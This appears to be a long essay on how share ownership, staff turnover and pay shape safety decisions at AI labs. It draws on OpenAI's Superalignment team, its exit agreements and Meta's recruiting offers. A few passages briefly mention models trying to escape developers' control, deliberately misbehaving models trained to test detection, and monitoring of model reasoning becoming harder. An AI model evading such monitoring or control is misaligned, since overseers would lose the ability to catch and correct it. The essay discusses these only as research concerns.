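| What Lena does | Cost of either measure | Benefit of preventing extinction | Benefit of preventing bankruptcy |
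|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every share | $200 million | $20 million | $600 million |
| Sells 95% before she decides | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Sells 95% after she decides, but before any accident | $200 million | $20 million | $30 million |

The bankruptcy measure works like Ines's extra safety test. Lena still accepts it if she sold her shares before deciding, but she rejects it if she plans to sell them soon afterwards, unless buyers see the risk and pay less for the shares.

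A later sale can't change her mind about the extinction measure in this way, because extinction would cost her the money whether or not she had sold. But it doesn't make her more careful either, because only sales made before the decision lower the cost.

Most real safety work probably reduces the risks of both bankruptcy and extinction. A test that catches a model trying to escape its developers' control might prevent an embarrassing incident, a ruinous one or something far worse. If one measure had both benefits and still cost 1%, it would be worth $620 million to Lena if she meant to keep her shares, almost all of it from avoiding bankruptcy. If she meant to sell 95% soon after deciding, it would be worth only $50 million to her, less than it cost her, and she would refuse. So the timing of share sales still matters when extinction is possible, at least for someone who counts only money.

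### What staying alive is worth

Counting only money treats being dead as no worse than being broke, and few people see it that way.

Governments need a figure for this when they decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth building. They use the value of a statistical life, the amount a large group of people would together pay for a precaution expected to save one of them. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million in 2025 terms. At that value, an average American would pay $14,200 to cut her chance of dying by one in a thousand, the same reduction that Lena's measure provides.

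Adding $14,200 to Lena's $20 million makes no difference. But the official figure reflects what ordinary people can afford, and a billionaire can pay much more to stay alive, so it is better to ask what fraction of her fortune she would give up.

To estimate this, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares the value of a year of life with what a person consumes in a year. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly six. For someone who counts only money, the ratio is one.

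Jones uses the ratio to ask how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone 10% richer each year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. The society should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption. Lena faces the same ten-to-one trade-off, since she would lose 1% of her wealth to avoid a 0.1% chance of extinction. If all her wealth is in shares, she should accept the measure when her own ratio is above ten.

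| Value of a year of Lena's life, in years of her spending | Benefit of the measure | Net result with all her money in shares | She accepts if shares are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only money counts) | $20 million | −$180 million | 10% of her fortune |
| 6 (the average American's ratio) | $120 million | −$80 million | 60% |
| 10 | $200 million | $0 | 100% |
| 15.2 (Lena's ratio if each doubling of spending adds equal satisfaction) | $304 million | +$104 million | Any level |

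The ratio usually rises with wealth, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person but an extra year of life doesn't. How fast it rises depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. In one version of Jones's model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the ratio reaches ten at about 55 times the average American's consumption, or $2.2 million a year. If Lena spends 2% of her fortune each year, or $400 million, her ratio is about 15.

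In another version, the value of extra money falls faster and satisfaction has an upper limit. The ratio then passes ten at only about $63,000 a year. This version implies that Lena would give up more than 98% of her spending for the measure, which would still leave her over $5 million a year.

Nobody has tested these formulas on people as rich as Lena, and the two versions give vastly different figures for how much she would pay. But she should accept under both. A founder who wants money mainly to spend on herself has little reason to risk her life for 1% more, even if she has never sold a share.

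Wanting to stay alive can also be a reason to oppose a safety measure, if the measure delays AI that would cure diseases. Jones considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%. Each year of delay would then add a 0.5% chance of death, so a delay of about ten weeks would cancel out the one in a thousand that Lena's measure adds to her chance of survival. In one of his scenarios, counting the lower death rate raises the one-time extinction risk worth taking from about 5% to 29%.

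This is a serious argument for speed, but it applies less to Lena than to someone older. If she is 40, her chance of dying this year is closer to 0.2%. Cures that halved it would lower her risk by only 0.1 percentage points a year, so the measure would leave her worse off only if it delayed them by more than a year. If rivals are about to develop similar AI, a delay at her company might hardly delay the cures.

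### Other people's lives

Lena doesn't need to be very altruistic for other people's lives to outweigh her shares. Counting only money, she was $180 million short of accepting. If she valued strangers' lives at the official $14.2 million each, she would need to care about fewer than 13,000 of them to close the gap. If she cared about the world's roughly 8.3 billion people equally, she would need to value each life at only about $22.

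Even if she plans to give her money away, losing $200 million to cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would do more good. That cut saves 8.3 million lives on average. To match that with $200 million, a charity would have to save lives for about $24 each, and no real charity comes close.

So anyone who believes these numbers and cares even slightly about strangers should accept the measure, however many shares she owns. This is the strongest argument that shareholdings are nearly irrelevant to extinction risk. A founder who rejects such a measure is more likely to be motivated by doubt that it would work, or fear of what rivals would do, than by greed.

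### Harm that no fortune could cover

A founder who cares only about her own money and life will ignore nearly all of the loss, even if she is given more shares. Someone who owned the whole $1 trillion company would pay $10 billion for the measure and protect only $1 billion of expected wealth. If the measure is worth $14,200 to each person, it is worth about $4.8 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States alone.

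In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) makes a similar calculation for the whole country. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and how well spending reduces it. In 65% of them, it was worth spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk, even if people placed no value on future generations. In a third, the best amount was zero, generally because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. He also notes that AI companies' decisions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no part in them.

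The law normally gets people to take account of harm to others by making them pay for it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why this fails when the harm is larger than the injurer's wealth. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of damage as if it caused only $30,000, because she can't lose more than she has. She may take too little care, or do something dangerous that she should have avoided. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

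Shavell's argument matters for disasters that people survive, because an extinction would leave nobody to sue. Suppose an accident at Lena's company does $5 trillion of damage, and the company can pay at most a fifth of that. Lena would lose her shares, but she would keep any cash from earlier sales, because shareholders aren't normally liable for a company's debts. If she had sold half her shares beforehand, she would lose $10 billion instead of $20 billion. So a catastrophe short of extinction is much more like the bankruptcy case, and selling soon after a risky decision protects her from it.

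Shavell considers several remedies, including a government requirement that companies insure against the harm they might cause. This works well if insurers can see how careful a company is and charge it accordingly. If they can't, the company may take even less care than before because someone else will pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the most insurance any one company can buy at about $20 billion, and says that nobody can commercially insure against extinction. But he expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that the two have common causes.

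Another option is to require a company to have a minimum level of wealth before it may do something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this could also exclude some companies that ought to be allowed to take part. Lena's company would pass almost any such test but could not pay for a $5 trillion accident. Courts could sometimes hold shareholders personally liable, which might recover the cash Lena had taken out, but her whole fortune would cover only 0.4% of the damage.

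Safety rules and criminal penalties don't depend on how much the company can pay. They are probably a better way to prevent the largest harms than any change to share pay, provided regulators know which precautions to demand.

### Money as influence

So far Lena's money has been something to spend or give away, but she may value it more as a way to influence how AI turns out. If she could spend the $200 million on outside safety research that cut extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points, she would be right to refuse the measure and fund the research.

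The measure might also slow her company down. Suppose the delay makes a careless rival two percentage points more likely to take the lead, and that extinction is ten points more likely if that rival leads. The delay then adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, twice what the measure removes, so a founder who cared only about humanity would refuse it.

But the rival's founder can make the same calculation about Lena. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though building artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In such a race, selling shares would do little to make a founder more careful.

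The argument from influence is also convenient for anyone who wants to stay rich. It is more believable from a founder who already spends heavily on outside safety research than from one who plans to start later. It also gives a founder a reason not to sell shares if selling would reduce her voting power, though some founders have arranged to keep control with very few shares.

### Misjudging small risks

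These calculations all assume that Lena knows the measure cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, but nobody could measure so small a change. Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. That difference of 5 percentage points is fifty times the reduction Lena is being asked to pay for.

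Trout describes research showing that people also tend either to round tiny probabilities down to zero or to give them far too much weight. They find it easier to imagine disasters that have happened before, and they often think their own chances are better than average. Trout expects these biases to be strong in a young industry full of confident founders. The bank chief executives who held most of their shares until the 2008 crash show that having a fortune at stake doesn't prevent overconfidence.

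If Lena rounds the 0.1 percentage points down to zero, she sees no benefit in the measure, however much she values her own life or anyone else's. She sees only its cost to her, which is $200 million if she has kept all her shares and $10 million if they make up 5% of her fortune. Either amount would be a financial reason to refuse, but she might accept the $10 million loss just to satisfy a worried colleague.

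Her shares could also affect her estimate of the risk. Suppose she values her life at the 15.2 years of spending in the table, so that she ought to accept the measure even with all her money in shares. To refuse it with a clear conscience and save $200 million, she would only have to persuade herself that it was about a third less effective than it really is. With 5% of her fortune in shares, she would have to believe it was about a thirtieth as effective as it really is, and refusing would save her only $10 million.

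## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the cost of short tenures

Much safety research takes years, and the people who start it may leave before they finish. Whatever their reasons for leaving, their employer loses what they know. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known example. OpenAI planned it as a four-year project, but it lasted ten months.

### A plan for four years

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. At the time, companies mostly made models behave by training them on people's ratings of their answers, which works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) therefore proposed building an AI about as capable as a human researcher in alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend, and then running it on a vast scale.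 Other AI systems would help to judge work too difficult for people to check. The team would also train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests caught them.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Leike wrote in a post that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Closing the team would therefore disrupt older work as well as new.

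OpenAI also promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. It made this promise to the problem as a whole rather than to the team itself. It expected other teams to contribute.

### The missing computing power

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said the team never received anything close to 20%. The team drew on the ordinary research budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews.

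One of these people said OpenAI never made clear how to count the 20%. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and that amount doubled every year. If it owed the team 20 units every year, the team's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. If it owed 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, the share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. OpenAI could also have left most of those 20 units until the final year, so nobody could have shown before 2027 that it had broken its promise. A New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

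A promise this vague depends on someone staying to insist that it be kept. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. He never returned to work after the boardroom crisis of November 2023. Five of the sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after that, while another said it had been bad from the start.

These accounts suggest that turnover and the team's shortage of computing power each contributed to the other. OpenAI was giving the team little computing power before the team's leaders resigned, so turnover can't explain the whole shortage. But the loss of one senior person probably made it worse.

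The executives involved in refusing the team's requests didn't stay long either. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Both left OpenAI in September 2024, almost three years before the four-year plan was due to end. Their departures fit the worry about short horizons, but there is no sign that either was planning to leave at the time of the refusals.

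Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in the same week of May 2024, and Leike publicly criticised the company as he left. OpenAI then reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Goldman (2024) wrote that OpenAI was merging the team into its broader research. Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing.

There is a reasonable case for that approach, since safety researchers who work alongside model builders can fix problems in models that people use. The disadvantage is that the same people have to divide their time between the next launch and work on future models.

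### What the team left behind

The team's main paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a stronger model. People will be the weak supervisors of a superintelligence, so the researchers used a small model about as capable as GPT-2 in place of human supervisors. They trained the much stronger GPT-4 on examples that the small model had labelled with many mistakes.

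On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than the small model that supervised it, which it could not have done by copying that model's mistakes. With the best method, it closed nearly 80% of the gap between the small model's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve with correct labels. The results were much worse when the task was to judge which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to how companies train models in practice.

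More work came out after the team closed. In June 2024 OpenAI published a method for finding millions of recognisable concepts inside GPT-4, with Sutskever and Leike among the authors. Later that month it described CriticGPT, a model that helps people spot errors in code written by AI.

By then many of the researchers had left or were about to leave. Fortune (2024) named eight who had left by August, besides Sutskever and Leike. Three of the eight were authors of the weak-to-strong paper, and OpenAI had dismissed two other authors in April. Counting Sutskever and Leike, seven of the paper's 12 authors had left within nine months of publishing it.

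Leike continued much of the programme at Anthropic, where he said his new team would work on AI-assisted supervision, weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research. Burns and several other former colleagues joined him. John Schulman took over alignment research at OpenAI in May and left for Anthropic in August. Other authors stayed at OpenAI, including Bowen Baker, who went on to lead research there on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

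OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. It broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on the subject, left. The Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's mission to staff and the public, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put safety under a research lead when Johannes Heidecke left in July 2026, the second time it had done so in less than two years. Heidecke had worked at OpenAI for about three years before he became head of safety systems in 2024. Promoting from within like this preserves more knowledge than the short list of job titles suggests.

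### How long people stay

The most widely quoted figures on retention come from the investment firm SignalFire (2025), which used LinkedIn profiles to count how many recruits were still at their company two years after joining. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the Anthropic recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023. The figure for Meta covers the whole company, because its AI lab has no separate LinkedIn profile.

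Unlike retention, average tenure measures how long current employees have been at a company so far, so hiring lowers it even if nobody leaves. If a company grows steadily at a rate *g* and staff leave at a rate *h*, both compounded continuously, average tenure is 1/(*g* + *h*) years. OpenAI's two-year retention of 67% means that *h* is about 0.20. Without growth, its average tenure would eventually settle at five years. Its research staff has been growing by about 97% a year, which makes *g* about 0.68 and cuts the average to just over one year.

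| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Average tenure without growth | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Average tenure with that growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 9.0 years | 152% | 1.0 year |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 8.0 years | 27% | 2.8 years |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.0 years | 97% | 1.1 years |
| Meta | 64% | 4.5 years | No figure | No figure |

The growth figures come from an analysis by the data company Zeki, described in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The tenures are estimates because they combine retention among all staff with growth among researchers and engineers. But the estimate for Anthropic seems about right, given its headcount. The company grew from 300 employees in late 2023 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so at most 6% of the later group can have been there for the whole period, and the formula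 also gives about 6%.

So the company with the best retention probably has the least experienced staff. That doesn't give them short horizons, since a researcher who joined last spring may expect to stay for ten years. A smaller share of her colleagues, though, can tell her why the last safety test was designed as it was. Those who know are still there, but hiring gives each of them many more newcomers to teach.

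SignalFire's figures are now old, and the one for Anthropic covers few people. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its 80% retention rate is probably based on not much more than 100 recruits. Chance could easily explain its two-point lead over Google DeepMind, but probably not its 13-point lead over OpenAI.

According to Zeki's newer data, in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

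These ratios measure growth as much as loyalty. If two labs each lose 100 people a year, and one hires 2,200 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2. Zeki's growth rates can be used to roughly separate the two effects. For every 100 researchers OpenAI had at the start of a year, it added 97, or 4.7 for each departure, so about 21 left, which is about 14% of its average headcount that year. The same calculation gives about 4% for Anthropic. It doesn't work for Google DeepMind, whose ratio has changed too much.

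At the retention rates SignalFire reports, it is risky to build a four-year project around particular people. An OpenAI recruit has about a 45% chance of staying four years. If two leaders decide independently, the chance that both stay is 20%, and even at Anthropic's rate it is 41%.

Ordinary turnover doesn't explain what happened to Superalignment, though. At OpenAI's usual rate, one or two of the weak-to-strong paper's 12 authors would have left in nine months, but seven did. By contrast, departures from the team behind AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, are in line with ordinary turnover. Nolan reports that 13 of its 2021 paper's 29 authors have left, which is about as many as would be expected by now at SignalFire's rate for DeepMind.

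### How fast organisations forget

Economists have measured the loss of know-how in factories, where output is easy to count. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) examined American shipyards that built nearly identical cargo ships, called Liberty ships, during the Second World War. Yards needed less labour per ship as they gained experience. The study treated each yard's knowledge as a stock that grew with every ship and shrank by a fixed percentage each month, then estimated which percentage best explained the yard's productivity.

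The estimated loss was about 25% a month, so a yard that stopped building ships would have kept only 3% of its knowledge after a year. That estimate is probably too high. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data and put the loss at roughly 4% to 6% a month, which would leave about half after a year.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found a similar rate in aircraft manufacturing, estimating that Lockheed lost 39% of its accumulated experience each year. He used data on the labour hours that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Hours per plane fell steeply at first, then rose again after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s. The hours should not have risen if workers only ever learned.

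None of this proves that departures cause forgetting. Argote and colleagues found no clear link between a shipyard's labour turnover and its productivity, perhaps because managers had divided the work into simple tasks that new workers could learn quickly. Benkard thought turnover and layoffs probably caused forgetting at Lockheed, but he had data on planes rather than workers.

The most direct evidence on turnover comes from retail stores. In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, Ton and Huckman (2008) used 48 months of data from a large American chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But turnover did no measurable harm in stores whose managers kept closely to the company's standard procedures.

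Ton and Huckman limit this conclusion to work that repeats known tasks, which includes some safety work. Suppose Ines runs a standard set of tests on every new model, and she has stopped using one group of questions because the answers had leaked into the training data. If she leaves without telling anyone, her successor may bring the questions back, and the next model will look safer than it is. A written note would prevent this mistake, but it would be much less help to someone taking over an unfinished research project, where the most valuable knowledge may be a sense of which ideas are worth trying.

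Whether people leave good notes also depends on their time horizons. It might take Ines two days to document her tests properly, and most of the benefit would come after she had left. If she expects to leave within a year, she has little personal reason to do it. A company can fix this by requiring the documentation before each release, which is much cheaper than persuading people to stay for ten years.

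### Does the knowledge really disappear?

When a safety researcher moves to a rival lab, she takes her experience with her. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, brought experience from other organisations when they joined OpenAI. Korbak had worked on alignment at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of the safety evaluator Apollo Research. They had also already started a paper with researchers from across the industry on monitoring AI systems' written reasoning.

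This is a good reply to the worry that the world has lost the knowledge, but it is less reassuring about any particular company, because people don't move evenly between companies. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. If the greatest danger comes from the least careful lab, moving safety experts to a lab that already has many of them doesn't help much. People who move also take with them what they know about making models more capable.

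Some people who leave come back, though not always to the same work. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as OpenAI's head of safety systems, left and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. In the summer of 2026 she was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

The shipyard evidence suggests that staff moves may help most when an organisation is new. Yards that opened later were more productive from the start, presumably because they had learned from the earlier ones. Once a yard was running, it no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards learned. By analogy, OpenAI's former staff may have passed on more by founding Anthropic in 2021 than later recruits can by joining an established lab, though a comparison with wartime shipbuilding is weak evidence.

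Published work also remains available after its authors leave. Anyone can read the weak-to-strong paper and repeat its experiments, including researchers at companies that none of its authors joined. But papers rarely describe the dozens of things that failed. Labs have also become more reluctant to publish, which means they lose more knowledge when someone resigns. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and that researchers found it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in the company's products. Safety researchers elsewhere would want to know about those weaknesses.

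A third reply is that knowledge in AI goes out of date so quickly that losing it hardly matters. Suppose the value of what a researcher learns halves each year. Counting the latest year's learning as 1, four years of experience are worth 1.875 and two years are worth 1.5, so a researcher with two years of experience has 80% as much useful knowledge as one with four. On these assumptions a lab doesn't need many veterans, but it does need people who have been there for more than a few months, and rapid hiring makes them a smaller share of the staff.

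There is some evidence that safety methods do become outdated this fast. Korbak and colleagues called the chance to monitor models' reasoning "fragile" in their paper, and by 2026 Korbak was investigating why monitoring had become harder in OpenAI's Astra models. Someone who had learned to monitor earlier models would have had to relearn part of the job.

But a researcher who has watched a method stop working knows something that a newcomer doesn't, and some knowledge never goes out of date, such as what a company promised to whom. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three say they acted within the company's working norms at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR in the investigation of an incident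 involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His successor can read the files but may have to ask METR what the two sides agreed by phone.

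## Staff who turned down money: OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta's offers

For years OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. Vox revealed this in May 2024. Most agreed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecast AI progress, refused and expected to lose about $1.7 million. In 2025 Meta offered some AI researchers far more than that to leave their employers and join it, and several declined.

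Refusing money looks like good evidence that someone cares about other things, though the strength of that evidence depends on what they stood to lose and what else they owned.

### How the exit agreements worked

Employees normally keep their vested shares whatever they later say about the company. Under OpenAI's exit paperwork, a departing employee would lose her vested units unless she signed a general release within 60 days, giving up legal claims against the company. The paperwork also contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to say anything negative about OpenAI. The clause lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the first Vox article, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

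In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign the exit agreement, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee declined to sign and took legal advice anyway. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his units and instead threatened that he would be unable to sell them in any future tender offer.

That was nearly as bad for him, because OpenAI had no stock market listing in prospect in 2024. An employee who left and was shut out of tender offers might hold shares worth millions of dollars on paper and never receive any of the money. OpenAI could still say truthfully that it had not taken back anyone's vested equity.

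Suppose Ines resigns after two years at a company with the same terms, holding 2,000 vested shares worth $150 each. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the company goes public at today's share price, and that otherwise she will never be able to sell outside a tender offer. The table shows what refusing to sign would cost her on average.

| What Ines sold before resigning | If the company cancels her shares | If it only shuts her out of tender offers |
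|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| 400 shares, the common 20% limit | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| Everything | $0 | $0 |

Once Ines has sold all her shares, the company can no longer use them to threaten her. Selling early means she would lose less money from a later accident, but it also lets her object without risking her savings. The calculation for her extra safety test didn't include that advantage.

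The advantage comes only after the sale. If Ines expects a tender offer next month and her managers decide who takes part, she has a strong reason to keep quiet until then. A company that holds a small sale every year and tightly limits how much each person can sell could give her that reason for most of her career.

### What Kokotajlo was ready to lose

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished, while TIME put it at about $2 million. On the forum LessWrong, he guessed that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. By that estimate, they would have had around $300,000 without it.

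He wrote on the forum that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. In a later statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, he said that he and his wife had thought hard about the choice, and that he had told OpenAI he considered the policy unethical.

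Evidence of motive is rarely this clear, since nobody was offering him more money to refuse and he expected to lose most of what his family owned. The money may have meant less to him than it would have to a colleague. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, and thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027. Someone with those views might care little about units he couldn't sell for years. But he could have given the money to safety research, and people on the forum debated whether that would have done more good than refusing.

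According to 80,000 Hours, he now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development. His independence has probably helped him there, though he could hardly have counted on that benefit when he refused.

Some people who signed may have cared about safety as much as he did. A colleague with young children, no other savings and seven days to decide might have signed despite sharing all of his worries.

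Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, faced a similar choice. OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his first shares were due to vest, saying he had leaked information. In his account, which Mowshowitz summarises, the company offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. His position was weaker than Kokotajlo's because he didn't yet own the shares, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take away equity Kokotajlo had already earned. Without the vesting cliff, most of the shares would already have been Aschenbrenner's, and OpenAI would have had less to bargain with.

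### OpenAI backs down

Sam Altman apologised the day after Vox's first article and said he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or block them from selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

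On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Newsio reports that in June OpenAI promised not to force leavers to sell their units back at "fair market value" and stopped excluding people who had joined competitors from its main tender offers. Current staff still had priority, so leavers were less certain of being able to sell. Goldman's figures suggest that as much as $400 million of eligible stock might have gone unsold in the December 2024 sale.

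Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of AI companies asked the companies for a broader promise not to retaliate against criticism about risk by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would cover excluding people from tender offers as well as cancelling their equity.

### Locked shares without silence

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of shares that he can't sell until the company lists and the lock-up ends. Within a day he publicly told former colleagues that the frontier labs were overvalued and advised them to sell in tender offers if they could. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the shares are a huge part of his net worth.

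Ho criticised OpenAI's price rather than its safety, and he was starting a company to sell training data to AI labs. Still, his case suggests that being unable to sell shares isn't enough on its own to silence people. If his posts had knocked 1% off OpenAI's value, they would have cost him about $7,000. Under the old exit agreements, similar remarks could have cost him all $700,000.

A lock-up ends on the same terms for all the staff it covers, but OpenAI's old rules let the company choose who could sell, so managers could treat a critic worse than everyone else. A company could therefore lengthen its staff's time horizons without gaining power over what they say. For example, it could give Marek's shares to an outside trustee, with instructions to release them after ten years whatever he had said. Marek would still lose money if an accident happened in year eight, but his managers couldn't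 withhold the shares to punish him for warning about it in year three.

Clawback rules like those for British bankers would need similar care, because an AI company that could cancel deferred pay for misconduct might treat an unauthorised warning as misconduct. Somebody outside the company should therefore decide whether misconduct has occurred.

### What Meta offered

In 2025 Meta was trying to catch up after a tepid reception for its Llama 4 model. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly kept a list of researchers he wanted to recruit for the lab (Fortune (2025)).

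The amount he offered them is still disputed. Wired's sources described packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year and some stock that vested immediately. The Decoder (2025) reports that at least ten such offers went to OpenAI employees. Information Age, also citing Wired, reports that supposedly none of the top earners came from OpenAI. Both reports could be right if the OpenAI staff who received the largest offers declined them.

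Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the figures were false and that people had misrepresented the company's pay "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The closest thing to a confirmed number is lower, at $100 million. Meta said internally that a few leadership roles would get total packages worth that much, according to a Chinese report, 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026).

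The terms matter as much as the amounts. Meta is a listed company, so a recruit whose stock vests immediately can normally sell it at the next opportunity. That part of the package counts as zero years in the pay-duration formula, whereas Marek, on an ordinary four-year grant, waited an average of more than two years for his shares.

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* says Meta's offers also included large cash bonuses and compensation for the equity recruits would forfeit by leaving. If Marek resigned after two years, he would normally lose $2 million of unvested shares, but a rival could remove that financial reason to stay by paying him the same amount. Vesting schedules therefore tie senior researchers to a company only until a rich competitor is willing to replace the shares they would lose.

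### Who went, who refused and where they are now

Meta reportedly hired as many as ten of OpenAI's leading researchers in this campaign. Zuckerberg also tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. When she refused to sell, he approached more than a dozen of its employees. He offered one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV's *What Meta Did After Mira Murati Rejected Mark Zuckerberg's Offer To Buy*. Tulloch and all the other employees he approached refused.

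Meta disputes this as well, saying it made offers to only a handful of people there (TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025)).

| Person | In mid-2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jiahui Yu | Left OpenAI for Meta | Left Meta in August 2026, after 14 months, to found a company |
| Ruoming Pang | Left Apple for Meta | Had left Meta by August 2026 |
| Andrew Tulloch | Refused Meta's offer | Later joined Meta, and was leaving it in September 2026 |
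| Luke Metz | Co-founder of Thinking Machines | Rejoined OpenAI early in 2026, then joined Meta in August |

We can learn little from one refusal, as Tulloch's case shows. He turned down Meta in the summer of 2025 but later worked there. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch then delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models.

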